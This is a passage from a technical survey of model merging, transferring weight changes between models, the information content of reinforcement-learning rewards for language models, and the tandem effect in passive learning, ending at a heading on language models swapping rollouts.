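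This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that measures of conflict between weights hardly predicted collapse, but the measures they tried were ratios, such as the share of weights that changed in opposite directions in two specialists. Lee and colleagues also found such ratios useless, and their own score uses the absolute size of the conflict. Size matters because opposite changes to most weights do little harm if every change is tiny.

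The size of the changes also explains why improving specialists can make the merged model worse. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training image specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but lowered the accuracy of models merged with the common methods by about 3 points. Lee and colleagues also found that further training at a higher learning rate improved both a specialist in Japanese web text and one in biomedical abstracts, but made their merge collapse.

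Their repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors, discards the smaller changes and shrinks the rest. It brought the mathematics and coding merge back to 81.4% on GSM8K. On harder competition problems, though, the repaired merge scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist. The repair mostly protects what the base model could already do, and much of the specialist's extra skill is still missing.

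The evidence that larger models merge better is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that they do, because the loss after merging nine specialists fell from 0.739 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 with 32 billion. But larger models usually have lower losses anyway, and $A(N)$, the part of the loss that depends on the number of specialists, was flat or fell only slightly. Cao and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In the Qwen2.5 family, averaging eight specialists reduced their performance by 13.7% at 3 billion weights and 19.0% at 14 billion, while results for the older T5 models improved with size. The choice of merging method does seem to matter less in larger models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), all methods did about equally well with models of 64 billion weights.

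All of these researchers chose or trained specialists with distinct skills. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged public models whose training often overlapped or conflicted, using up to 12 for each base model. Of the six methods, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best single model in the merge, usually by less than 1%.

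### Rewards and examples

Specialists trained on rewards seem to merge better than those trained on examples. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, once from examples and once with GRPO, and merged the specialists in pairs. The table gives their scores before and after merging with TIES, averaged over the pairs that include each task.

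| Task | Examples, alone | Examples, merged | Rewards, alone | Rewards, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

The average loss was 19% for models trained on examples and 7.1% for those trained on rewards. With plain averaging, the losses were much closer, at 22% and 17%.

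Ren and colleagues give three reasons, and the best supported is that reward training changes the weights less. In mathematics, the size of the change was 6.50 for training on given examples, 2.36 for training on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for GRPO. A model's own answers are already fairly probable, so making them more probable takes only small changes. GRPO's steps also shrink as more of the model's attempts succeed, whereas training on examples keeps changing the weights. Finally, GRPO also learns from failed attempts, and leaving these out made the merges worse.

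Ren and colleagues also added random changes as large as those caused by merging, and these did little harm to either kind of model. So the damage to the models trained on examples depended on the direction of the changes that came from the other specialist, as well as their size.

The weak results with plain averaging may have to do with which weights each specialist changes. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) examines three agents trained from one base model with rewards for coding, using tools and handling long texts. McClendon (2026) recounts in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that training changed between 3.2% and 54.3% of the weights, depending on the agent. If only one of the three agents has changed a weight, averaging cuts that change to a third, even though no other agent's change conflicts with it. The proposed remedy,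 RAM, averages only the changes that agents share and keeps or strengthens the rest.

McClendon also compared merging with training on all the tasks at once, which most work on merging does not do. He trained one agent on easy tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps, another on medium tasks, and a third on both. Merging the two specialists worked as well as training one agent on both sets, but each specialist alone also did about as well. All of them solved between 12% and 16% of 168 test tasks. Differences of one or two tasks are far too small to rank the models, so the experiment shows that merging did no obvious harm, but not whether the merged agent combined what the specialists had learned.

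### Moving a weight change to another model

A fine-tuned skill would be more useful if it could be carried over when its base model is replaced. The simplest approach is to add the old version's task vector to the new version. This can go wrong, as it does with P and Q. The lesson "steeper for positive inputs" raises P's first output weight by 0.2. In Q, the first unit responds to negative inputs, so the same change makes the output steeper for negative inputs instead.

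When developers make a new version of a model by training the old one further, its features should stay in much the same places. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests this by adding the difference between an old base model and its fine-tuned version to a newer base model. Without further training, the result was often about as good as the newer model's own fine-tuned version. Success depends on what changed between versions. In *ReLoRA* (2026), an adapter trained on Llama-3.1-8B worked much better on some later variants of that model than on others. ReLoRA is based on the premise that an update may alter the features the adapter relies on.

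Models that share an architecture but not their early training are a harder case. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) compares two such image models. The directions in which their weights should move matched well in some layers and poorly in others, so adding the whole task vector made the new model worse. The proposed method uses a few examples to estimate which way each of the new model's weights should move, and keeps only the changes in the task vector that go the same way.

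Developers can also try to isolate one stage of training before moving it. Suppose reinforcement learning turned checkpoint $B$ into a reasoning model $R$, and a developer wants to give that skill to $V$, a model that handles images. The full difference is

$$R-V=(R-B)+(B-V).$$

Blending $V$ with $R$ brings in both parts, although only $R-B$ comes from the reinforcement learning. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) therefore transfers only the dominant directions of $R-B$. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) similarly takes a model trained with GRPO, subtracts one trained on examples using the same data, and adds the difference to another model. Adding the difference at full strength worked consistently.

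When the layers have different widths, the numbers no longer correspond at all. Filling the gaps with zeros caused a large drop in performance in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026). Its method, BiCo, feeds a few examples to both models, works out how their internal signals correspond, and converts the task vector accordingly. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) takes a similar approach. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions in the models' weights, which requires no examples, and reports successful transfers of adapters among the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. These are still research methods, and a developer has to test each converted adapter.

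Even finding a public adapter that fits is difficult. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked 80 randomly chosen adapters, 40 for each of two families of base models. Only six passed for the specified base model. Of those that would load, 66% were for a different base model and another 18% had changes too close to zero to have much effect. Many of the mismatched adapters would work well on the right version of the base model, so the result mostly shows how easily a user can pick the wrong adapter.

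An old adapter sometimes has nowhere to attach in a new model. *Heirloom* (2026) considers a phone that has adapted a small language model to its owner. The adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes. The replacement model has fewer layers, a different attention mechanism in three quarters of them, and a vocabulary that numbers its tokens differently. *Heirloom* distills the old personal model into the replacement instead of converting the adapter.

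## What changes when agents learn from rewards?

In Ren and colleagues' mathematics runs, training on rewards changed the weights far less than training on examples did, even though the two use nearly the same gradient. With rewards, the learner's own policy produces the data, and each attempt gives very little feedback.

### The policy gradient

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. If a developer supplies the answer, training moves the weights along

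$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which makes every token of that answer more probable. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set this beside the policy gradient, the rule behind GRPO and most other reinforcement learning for language models:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

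Here $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer, $J$ is the average reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers that the model writes. The formula follows because $J$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)$ over all possible answers, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The formula does not include the gradient of $R$, so the reward can come from a test suite that returns only pass or fail.

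A policy with one weight shows how much weaker this signal can be. Suppose a model chooses between two repairs for the payment fault and picks the right one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is then $1-p$. At $p=0.01$, training on an example of the right repair gives a gradient of 0.99. With a reward of 1 for the right repair and 0 for the wrong one, on average 99 attempts in 100 contribute nothing and one contributes 0.99, so the average gradient is 0.0099. Whenever only one answer earns the reward, the average policy gradient is $p$ times the gradient from an example of that answer.

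Most methods replace the reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as GRPO's group average. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy. It doesn't change the direction of the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

Training on rewards also changes the behavior agents end up with. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on nine million games in a made-up puzzle world. In one kind of game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but for 5% of chests it never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. The player in the training games switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the chance that the chest was one of the 5%, which is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The models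 learned to hedge in the same way and assigned the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%.

If only one try is left, the hammer wins with probability $b$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-b)$, where $b$ is the believed probability that the key is useless, so the hammer is the better choice once $b$ passes 44%. After reinforcement learning, the models assigned the hammer a probability of 10% after one failure and 77% after two. Examples had taught them how often the player made each choice, and rewards moved them towards whichever choice won more often.

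### Many actors, one learner

A developer can divide a fixed set of examples among copies of a network before training starts, but rollouts don't exist until some copy has acted, and producing them is often the slowest part of training. Developers therefore usually run many actors, which are copies that only collect rollouts, and one learner, which computes gradients from all the rollouts and sends the new weights back to the actors.

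Pooling is especially useful when successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a copy that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding even once. A hundred such copies will have about ten successes between them. Each success changes the shared weights, so the 90 or so copies that only failed also become more likely to succeed.

In 2016, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published A3C, an early method in which copies of an agent learn by updating shared weights. Up to 16 copies of the agent played separate instances of a video game on one computer. Every few moves, each copy computed a gradient from its own play and applied it to the shared weights without waiting for the others. The copies were in different parts of the game at any moment, so their combined experience was more varied than one player's.

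IMPALA, which Lasse Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, moved the gradient computation to a central learner. The actors sent it rollouts instead of gradients, and it could process these in large batches on fast chips. The system handled 250,000 frames per second, more than 30 times as many as A3C on a single machine. One set of weights learned 30 tasks at once and did better on them than agents trained separately on each task.

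Both systems have the same drawback. The learner keeps changing the weights while an actor finishes a rollout, so the policy that produced the rollout is out of date by the time the learner receives it. Researchers call such rollouts stale.

Staleness is a bigger problem for language models, because an attempt at a hard problem can run to many thousands of tokens and some attempts take much longer than others. In a synchronous system, the learner can't take a step until the slowest attempt finishes, so most of the chips wait. An asynchronous system avoids the wait by generating and training at the same time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that attempts then become stale both while an actor is writing them and while they wait for the learner. If the learner takes one step a minute, an attempt that took 20 minutes to write and waited another 10 is 30 steps old when the learner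 uses it.

In AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, different versions of the policy may generate the beginning and end of one rollout. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes PACE, a method that discards the stalest rollouts first and discards more of them when the waiting pool is fuller.

### The importance ratio

Instead of throwing old rollouts away, the learner can reweight them. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the rollouts and $\pi$ the current one. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the answer,

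$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}f(y)\right]=\sum_y\mu(y)\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)].$$

The fraction is the importance ratio. Suppose the old policy chose the right repair 10% of the time and the current policy chooses it 20% of the time. Of 100 old rollouts, ten contain the right repair. Their ratio is 0.2/0.1, or 2, so they count as 20. The other 90 have a ratio of 0.8/0.9, so they count as 80. The weighted rollouts have the proportions that the current policy would have produced, provided the old policy tried everything the current one might do. That condition is much harder to meet when the rollouts come from a separate agent.

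For long answers, the exact correction is nearly useless because a handful of rollouts would determine the whole step. An answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the current policy, the answer's ratio is about 21,000, and if each is 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004.

Most methods therefore limit the ratios in some way. PPO, the method from which GRPO takes its update rule, uses

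$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$, $A_t$ is its advantage, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.1 to 0.2. With $\epsilon=0.2$, once a token from a successful answer has become 20% more probable than it was for the actor, that rollout stops pushing it up. CISPO also clips the ratios token by token, GSPO clips a ratio that it first adjusts for the answer's length, and M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the batch as a whole is within a set limit. These limits keep the steps stable, but the average step no longer matches the true policy gradient exactly.

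Beren Millidge's blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts language models with older game-playing agents, which could learn from stored rollouts of almost any age. With language models, tiny numerical differences between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model on it can make a run collapse, even if both load identical weights. Morris and colleagues used truncated importance ratios to reduce a mismatch of this kind.

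Millidge speculates that the difference comes from how much the network has already learned. An untrained agent learns mainly through noise, so a slightly wrong average direction does it little harm. A large language model has already been trained extensively, so almost any direction other than the right one makes it worse.

If that is right, better corrections should let language models learn from older rollouts, and some evidence suggests they do. *COPC* (2026) points out that staleness also affects the advantages, the estimates of how well each action turned out, because they depend on a policy that has since changed. Its method corrects both these estimates and the weighting of the rollouts. The gains persisted with rollouts 64 steps old, and training ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

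### How much can one attempt teach?

A pass or fail can tell the learner only as much as it didn't already expect. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, a pass carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information and a failure carries $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, known as the binary entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* uses this to compare rewards with examples. When only one answer is right, an example of that answer carries $-\log_2p$ bits.

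| Chance of success | Most bits from a pass or fail | Bits from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

The gap is widest where a learner has the most to learn. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, so a model that starts from nothing spends most of its training in the bottom rows. The essay's claim that rewards are more informative at success rates above one half rests on comparing an average with a single case. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether an attempt passed, so on average the answer is at least as informative as the pass or fail.

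John Schulman's 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, proves that the limit applies to the whole update, however many weights it changes. For one rollout, the policy gradient is a product $S\cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability and $A$ is the advantage. The learner can compute $S$ before it knows the reward, so all the information in the update about what earns a reward comes from the single number $A$. If $A$ can take $B$ different values, that is at most $\log_2B$ bits.

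Rewards supply surprisingly little information in real training runs. In one of Schulman's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which at one bit per attempt is about 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for that model, of rank 1, has three million parameters, so it should have had more than enough room for this information, and it did learn as well as full training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, made 5.3 million attempts, so by the same count its rewards supplied less than a megabyte.

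The limit holds for policy gradients, but other algorithms could learn more from each attempt. In the payment case, the most informative part of the first agent's rollout is the payment service's odd reply. A policy gradient only makes the agent's own actions more or less probable, depending on whether the tests passed, so it doesn't train the agent to predict that reply. An agent that also learned to predict its environment could learn from the reply itself. A teacher can also give denser feedback by scoring every token. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model's own reflections on its attempts.

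Morris and colleagues argue that the few bits a model gets from rewards can improve it so much because nearly all of them concern the task. Over many attempts, whatever helps correlates with the reward, while accidental differences in wording cancel out. A worked example doesn't show which tokens matter, so the model has to learn them all as if they were equally important. Millidge makes the same argument and adds that training a model on its own successful answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though the loss then covers every token. However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that such imitation is sometimes surprisingly competitive.

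A few bits are enough only when the model is already close to what the task requires. A few million pass-or-fail rewards could not teach a network English. Developers therefore often train a model first on text that resembles the task, which Millidge calls mid-training, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues tested how small an update can be if it has to hold only what rewards teach. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, is built from the base model's own weights. For each block of weights $W$, a singular value decomposition writes the block as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest and lets training remix them:

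$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^\top.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the decomposition. They stay fixed, as do the random matrices $P_i$. Training adjusts only the coefficients $v_i$, which many blocks can share. The smallest version has one trainable number for the whole model.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), the model reached 91% under GRPO and 83% under supervised training on worked solutions. With 120 numbers, it reached 95% and 84%. Supervised training worked best with updates of at least a million numbers.

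The size of the improvement depends on the untrained model's score, and the paper gives two figures for it. The text gives 76%, but a table of results on harder problems gives 88.2% on the same test, a figure from another team's work. The two measurements may have used different prompts or different ways of extracting the answer. Training the 13 numbers added 15 points if the model started at 76%, but only about 3 if it started at 88.2%, in which case supervised training lowered the score. The 8-point difference between the two methods is the same with either baseline.

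The harder tests leave more room to improve and are better evidence. Morris and colleagues ran a separate experiment for these tests, training on 8,523 difficult problems. The table shows results for three of the six tests and the average across all six, including GSM8K.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
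| 13 | 91.8 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 gave 87%. AIME and AMC are school competitions with only a few dozen problems each, so the score on each is rough, but the averages rise fairly steadily.

The GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. By the count above, the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208. The model therefore needed far less information than even its rewards could supply. This fits Morris and colleagues' guess that it already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

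The result may not carry over to every model or subject. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters. The experiments covered only mathematics.

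Other work suggests that reward updates are simple in general, though not this small. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that models retained virtually all their reasoning ability when researchers kept only the strongest pattern in the change to each block of weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) matched full reinforcement learning by training a random 1% of the weights, which would still be 76 million weights in a model of this size.

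*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also provides evidence from robot control. On one set of tasks, training certain parts of a model with reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 42.2% to 87.5%. Keeping only the four strongest patterns in the change to each block gave 88.4%, while keeping only the rest of the change gave 53.8%.

A result that takes many attempts to find may therefore take very little data to send. One developer could make 90,000 attempts and send what was learned in 26 bytes, less than the note about code 200. But the receiver needs exactly the same base model, because $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from its weights. It also needs the same random matrices and the same rule for which blocks share coefficients. The signs in the decomposition must match too, because flipping a pattern's sign in both $U$ and $V$ leaves $W$ unchanged but can change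 the adapter. The receiver can easily recreate the random matrices from a shared seed, but the base model takes up about 15 gigabytes.

### Does reward training add abilities or bring them out?

If 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics so much, the model probably had most of the ability already. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is true of such training in general in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and most later work on the question responds to it.

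Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has success rate $q$ on a problem, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-q)^k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful but can no longer solve the second problem.

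Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Of 25 very hard school problems that a base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger teacher's answers could solve problems that their base models could not.

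Experiments with random rewards also support this view. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on mathematics tests after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training can only have strengthened what the model already tended to do. The same training lowered another model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.

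But reinforcement learning can produce new abilities in other settings. Patel's example is AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in one game against a human champion followed a strategy nobody had taught it. AlphaGo learned largely by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was and its success rate stayed near one half, where rewards provide the most information. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning also gives language models new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested openly available models from early 2025 or before, so their results are weak evidence about the much longer training runs of late 2026.

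The dispute is partly over what "already present" means. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even random typing would produce a correct proof given enough attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training makes behaviours within the model's reach more reliable or extends that reach. That is a better question, though the answer still depends on how many attempts the model is allowed when deciding what is within reach.

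One reply is that improving the parts of a skill can give a model a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model could already do each step, but completing the proof is in practice a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning adds abilities in this way. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also cites two 2025 studies in which trained models did things that extensive sampling from the base model had not produced. One studied prolonged training, and the other studied tasks that combine simpler skills.

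Clay and colleagues argue instead that the limit comes from sparse rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. Also rewarding five parts of the solution raised it to 92.2%, and some of the model's solutions differed from the one the researchers had.

This shows that detailed rewards teach faster, but it is poor evidence of a new ability. A model with a success rate of 3.9% would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model had the ability from the start. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model so that it never gave the right answer, neither reward brought that answer back. The detailed reward also contained much information about the solution that somebody had to know beforehand.

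Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then used GRPO on a wider set. Since the new solutions came from the teacher, the gain may come as much from imitation as from rewards. Still, the method shows how a few examples can get a learner past problems where every attempt fails.

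Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give the clearest account of when rewards alone are enough. In some of their puzzle worlds, the training games almost never showed the player switching tools in time. When the right switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer because using the key kept winning. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

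Whether a run learned to switch depended on the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups expected, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. With 10 expected, the chance was one in ten, and with 80 it was nine in ten. Dividing the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 instead of 4 cut the share of successful runs from nine in ten to one in ten, because a second winner in a group adds little. The figure of 35 is specific to small models in an artificial world, but the same kind of count predicted success across model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million weights.

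In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine rules tested or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool for one rule during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success on any rule had evidently strengthened a general habit of switching, which the model then applied to this rule too.

Spreading successes across separate learners therefore hinders learning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also divided one training budget among several independent runs, each starting from the same base model. A single run with the full budget learned to switch in nine of ten trials, but splitting the budget among eight runs produced at least one model that learned to switch in only three of ten.

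## Can one agent learn from another's experience?

Agents that train separately can still benefit from one another's successes if they exchange rollouts. In experiments with video games, however, a second agent usually learned much less from the same rollouts than the agent that produced them did.

### The tandem experiments

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that one walked while the other rode in a small carriage that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw nearly the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to use its sight properly.

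*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a similar experiment with neural networks. An active agent played an Atari video game and learned from its own play. A passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order, but played only when the researchers tested it. The two agents had the same design and learning rule but different random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse. Scott Fujimoto and colleagues had seen the same result in 2019. Ostrovski and colleagues named it the tandem effect, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

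These agents' networks estimated the value of each action, the total reward to expect after taking it, and the agents usually took the action with the highest estimate. After 100 million steps of play, the active and passive networks gave their highest estimates to different actions in more than 75% of situations on average, even though they had trained on the same data.

Suppose, for example, that going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2, and that the active agent goes left 99 times in 100. The passive agent then gets very little data about going right. If its network wrongly values going right at 11, it will go right every time it plays, but its training data contain few examples that could correct the error. An agent that learns from its own play tends to test its overestimates. If the active agent's network made the same mistake, the agent would go right, collect 2, and lower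 the estimate.

The effect occurs even when both agents start with the same weights. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained one agent, copied it, and stopped training the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on records of those games. Because the two had identical weights at the moment of copying, the data matched what the copy would have produced itself at that point. The copy's play still collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it was training on records of a skill it already had.

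### Three possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with bootstrapping, which means using the network's own estimates as part of its training targets. After an action $a$ in situation $s$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the network moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action it considers best in $s'$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. An error in one estimate can therefore spread to others. To test this, the researchers computed the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates, so that both networks trained towards the same numbers. The passive network stopped overestimating values, but it still failed to learn well in all but the easiest games.

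One copied agent was trained without bootstrapping, by predicting the total rewards that actually followed in the recorded games. Its predictions became accurate, but its play still collapsed. So bootstrapping makes the errors worse but does not cause them.

Gaps in the data mattered more. When the active agent took random actions more often, its data contained more examples of actions it would normally avoid, and the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. A larger store of past play slowed the passive agent's decline but mostly did not prevent it. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its lower score was not simply due to too little training.

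Other researchers have trained good agents entirely on stored rollouts, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In 2020, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues did this for Atari games, using an agent's full training history of 200 million steps. The store in the tandem experiments held one million, and Ostrovski and colleagues think this explains why the results differed. Common offline methods also keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, or assign low values to actions that are rare in the data.

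The third explanation is that the same weights in a network contribute to many estimates, so training on one action also shifts the estimates for others. A table stores a separate estimate for every action in every situation, so new data about going left don't affect the estimate for going right. To see how much this mattered, the researchers copied the lower layers from the active network and let the passive network train only the rest. The fewer layers the passive network trained, the better it did, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last of five.

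A passive agent also improved when it could play for itself. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

Imitating the active network's outputs worked much better than learning from its experience. The researchers trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, a form of distillation. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. A rollout shows only the result of the action the agent took, whereas the outputs also include values for the actions it didn't take. In the example above, the outputs would show that going right is worth about 2, which the rollouts hardly show. The outputs still cover only situations the active agent reached, which may be why a gap remained in other games.

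### Replications and robots

The effect has held up in later experiments with different agents and more varied data. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten agents that shared all their data, so each agent generated only a tenth of the data it learned from. In most of 55 Atari games and three of four simulated movement tasks, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained alone on the same total amount of play. Earlier researchers had often reported only how the group performed when its members voted on each action, and voting in many cases made up for their weaker individual performance.

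Lin and colleagues also ran a tandem experiment in which the passive agent played 10% of the games but still did much worse than the active agent. Members of the ten-agent groups also produced 10% of their own data, but they did better than this passive agent, even though the rest of their data came from nine different policies instead of one. The wider range of experience probably offset some of the harm of learning from other agents' data. Making the agents more alike improved their individual scores but reduced the benefit of voting.

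In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and then practises inside the model's predictions. Over 31 simulated tasks, many involving robots, passive agents still tended to do worse than active ones, even though the laws of motion the model has to learn are the same whoever collects the data.

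A policy can learn to exploit errors in the model. If the model predicts a high reward where there is none, the policy learns to go there. An active agent would visit that place, find no reward and correct its model, but a passive agent keeps practising with the error. In one maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route had appeared in the training data a median of 650 times. The passive agent that received the data in the original order went to places that the data barely covered, with a median of 37 appearances.

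An agent could fix this by collecting a little experience of its own. One agent, which used its prediction errors to decide when to collect new data, matched the active agent after collecting only 6% as much data as it had received. Chen and colleagues also found that data from deliberate exploration helped, while expert demonstrations alone were not enough. They recommend recording some exploration along with expert demonstrations.

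Real robots have shown a similar pattern. In 2018, Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google trained a network called QT-Opt on 580,000 grasp attempts pooled from seven robot arms. After training on only these stored attempts, it picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Adding 28,000 attempts the network made itself raised its success rate to 96%.

Pooling is harder when the robots have different bodies. In 2023, Google DeepMind and academic laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Most of them show a robot under human control, so a network can learn by imitating the recorded actions, without estimating values. For laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods. When a laboratory had plenty of data, the same model did no better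 than one trained on that laboratory's data alone, but a larger model trained on the pooled recordings did.

### Language models that swap rollouts

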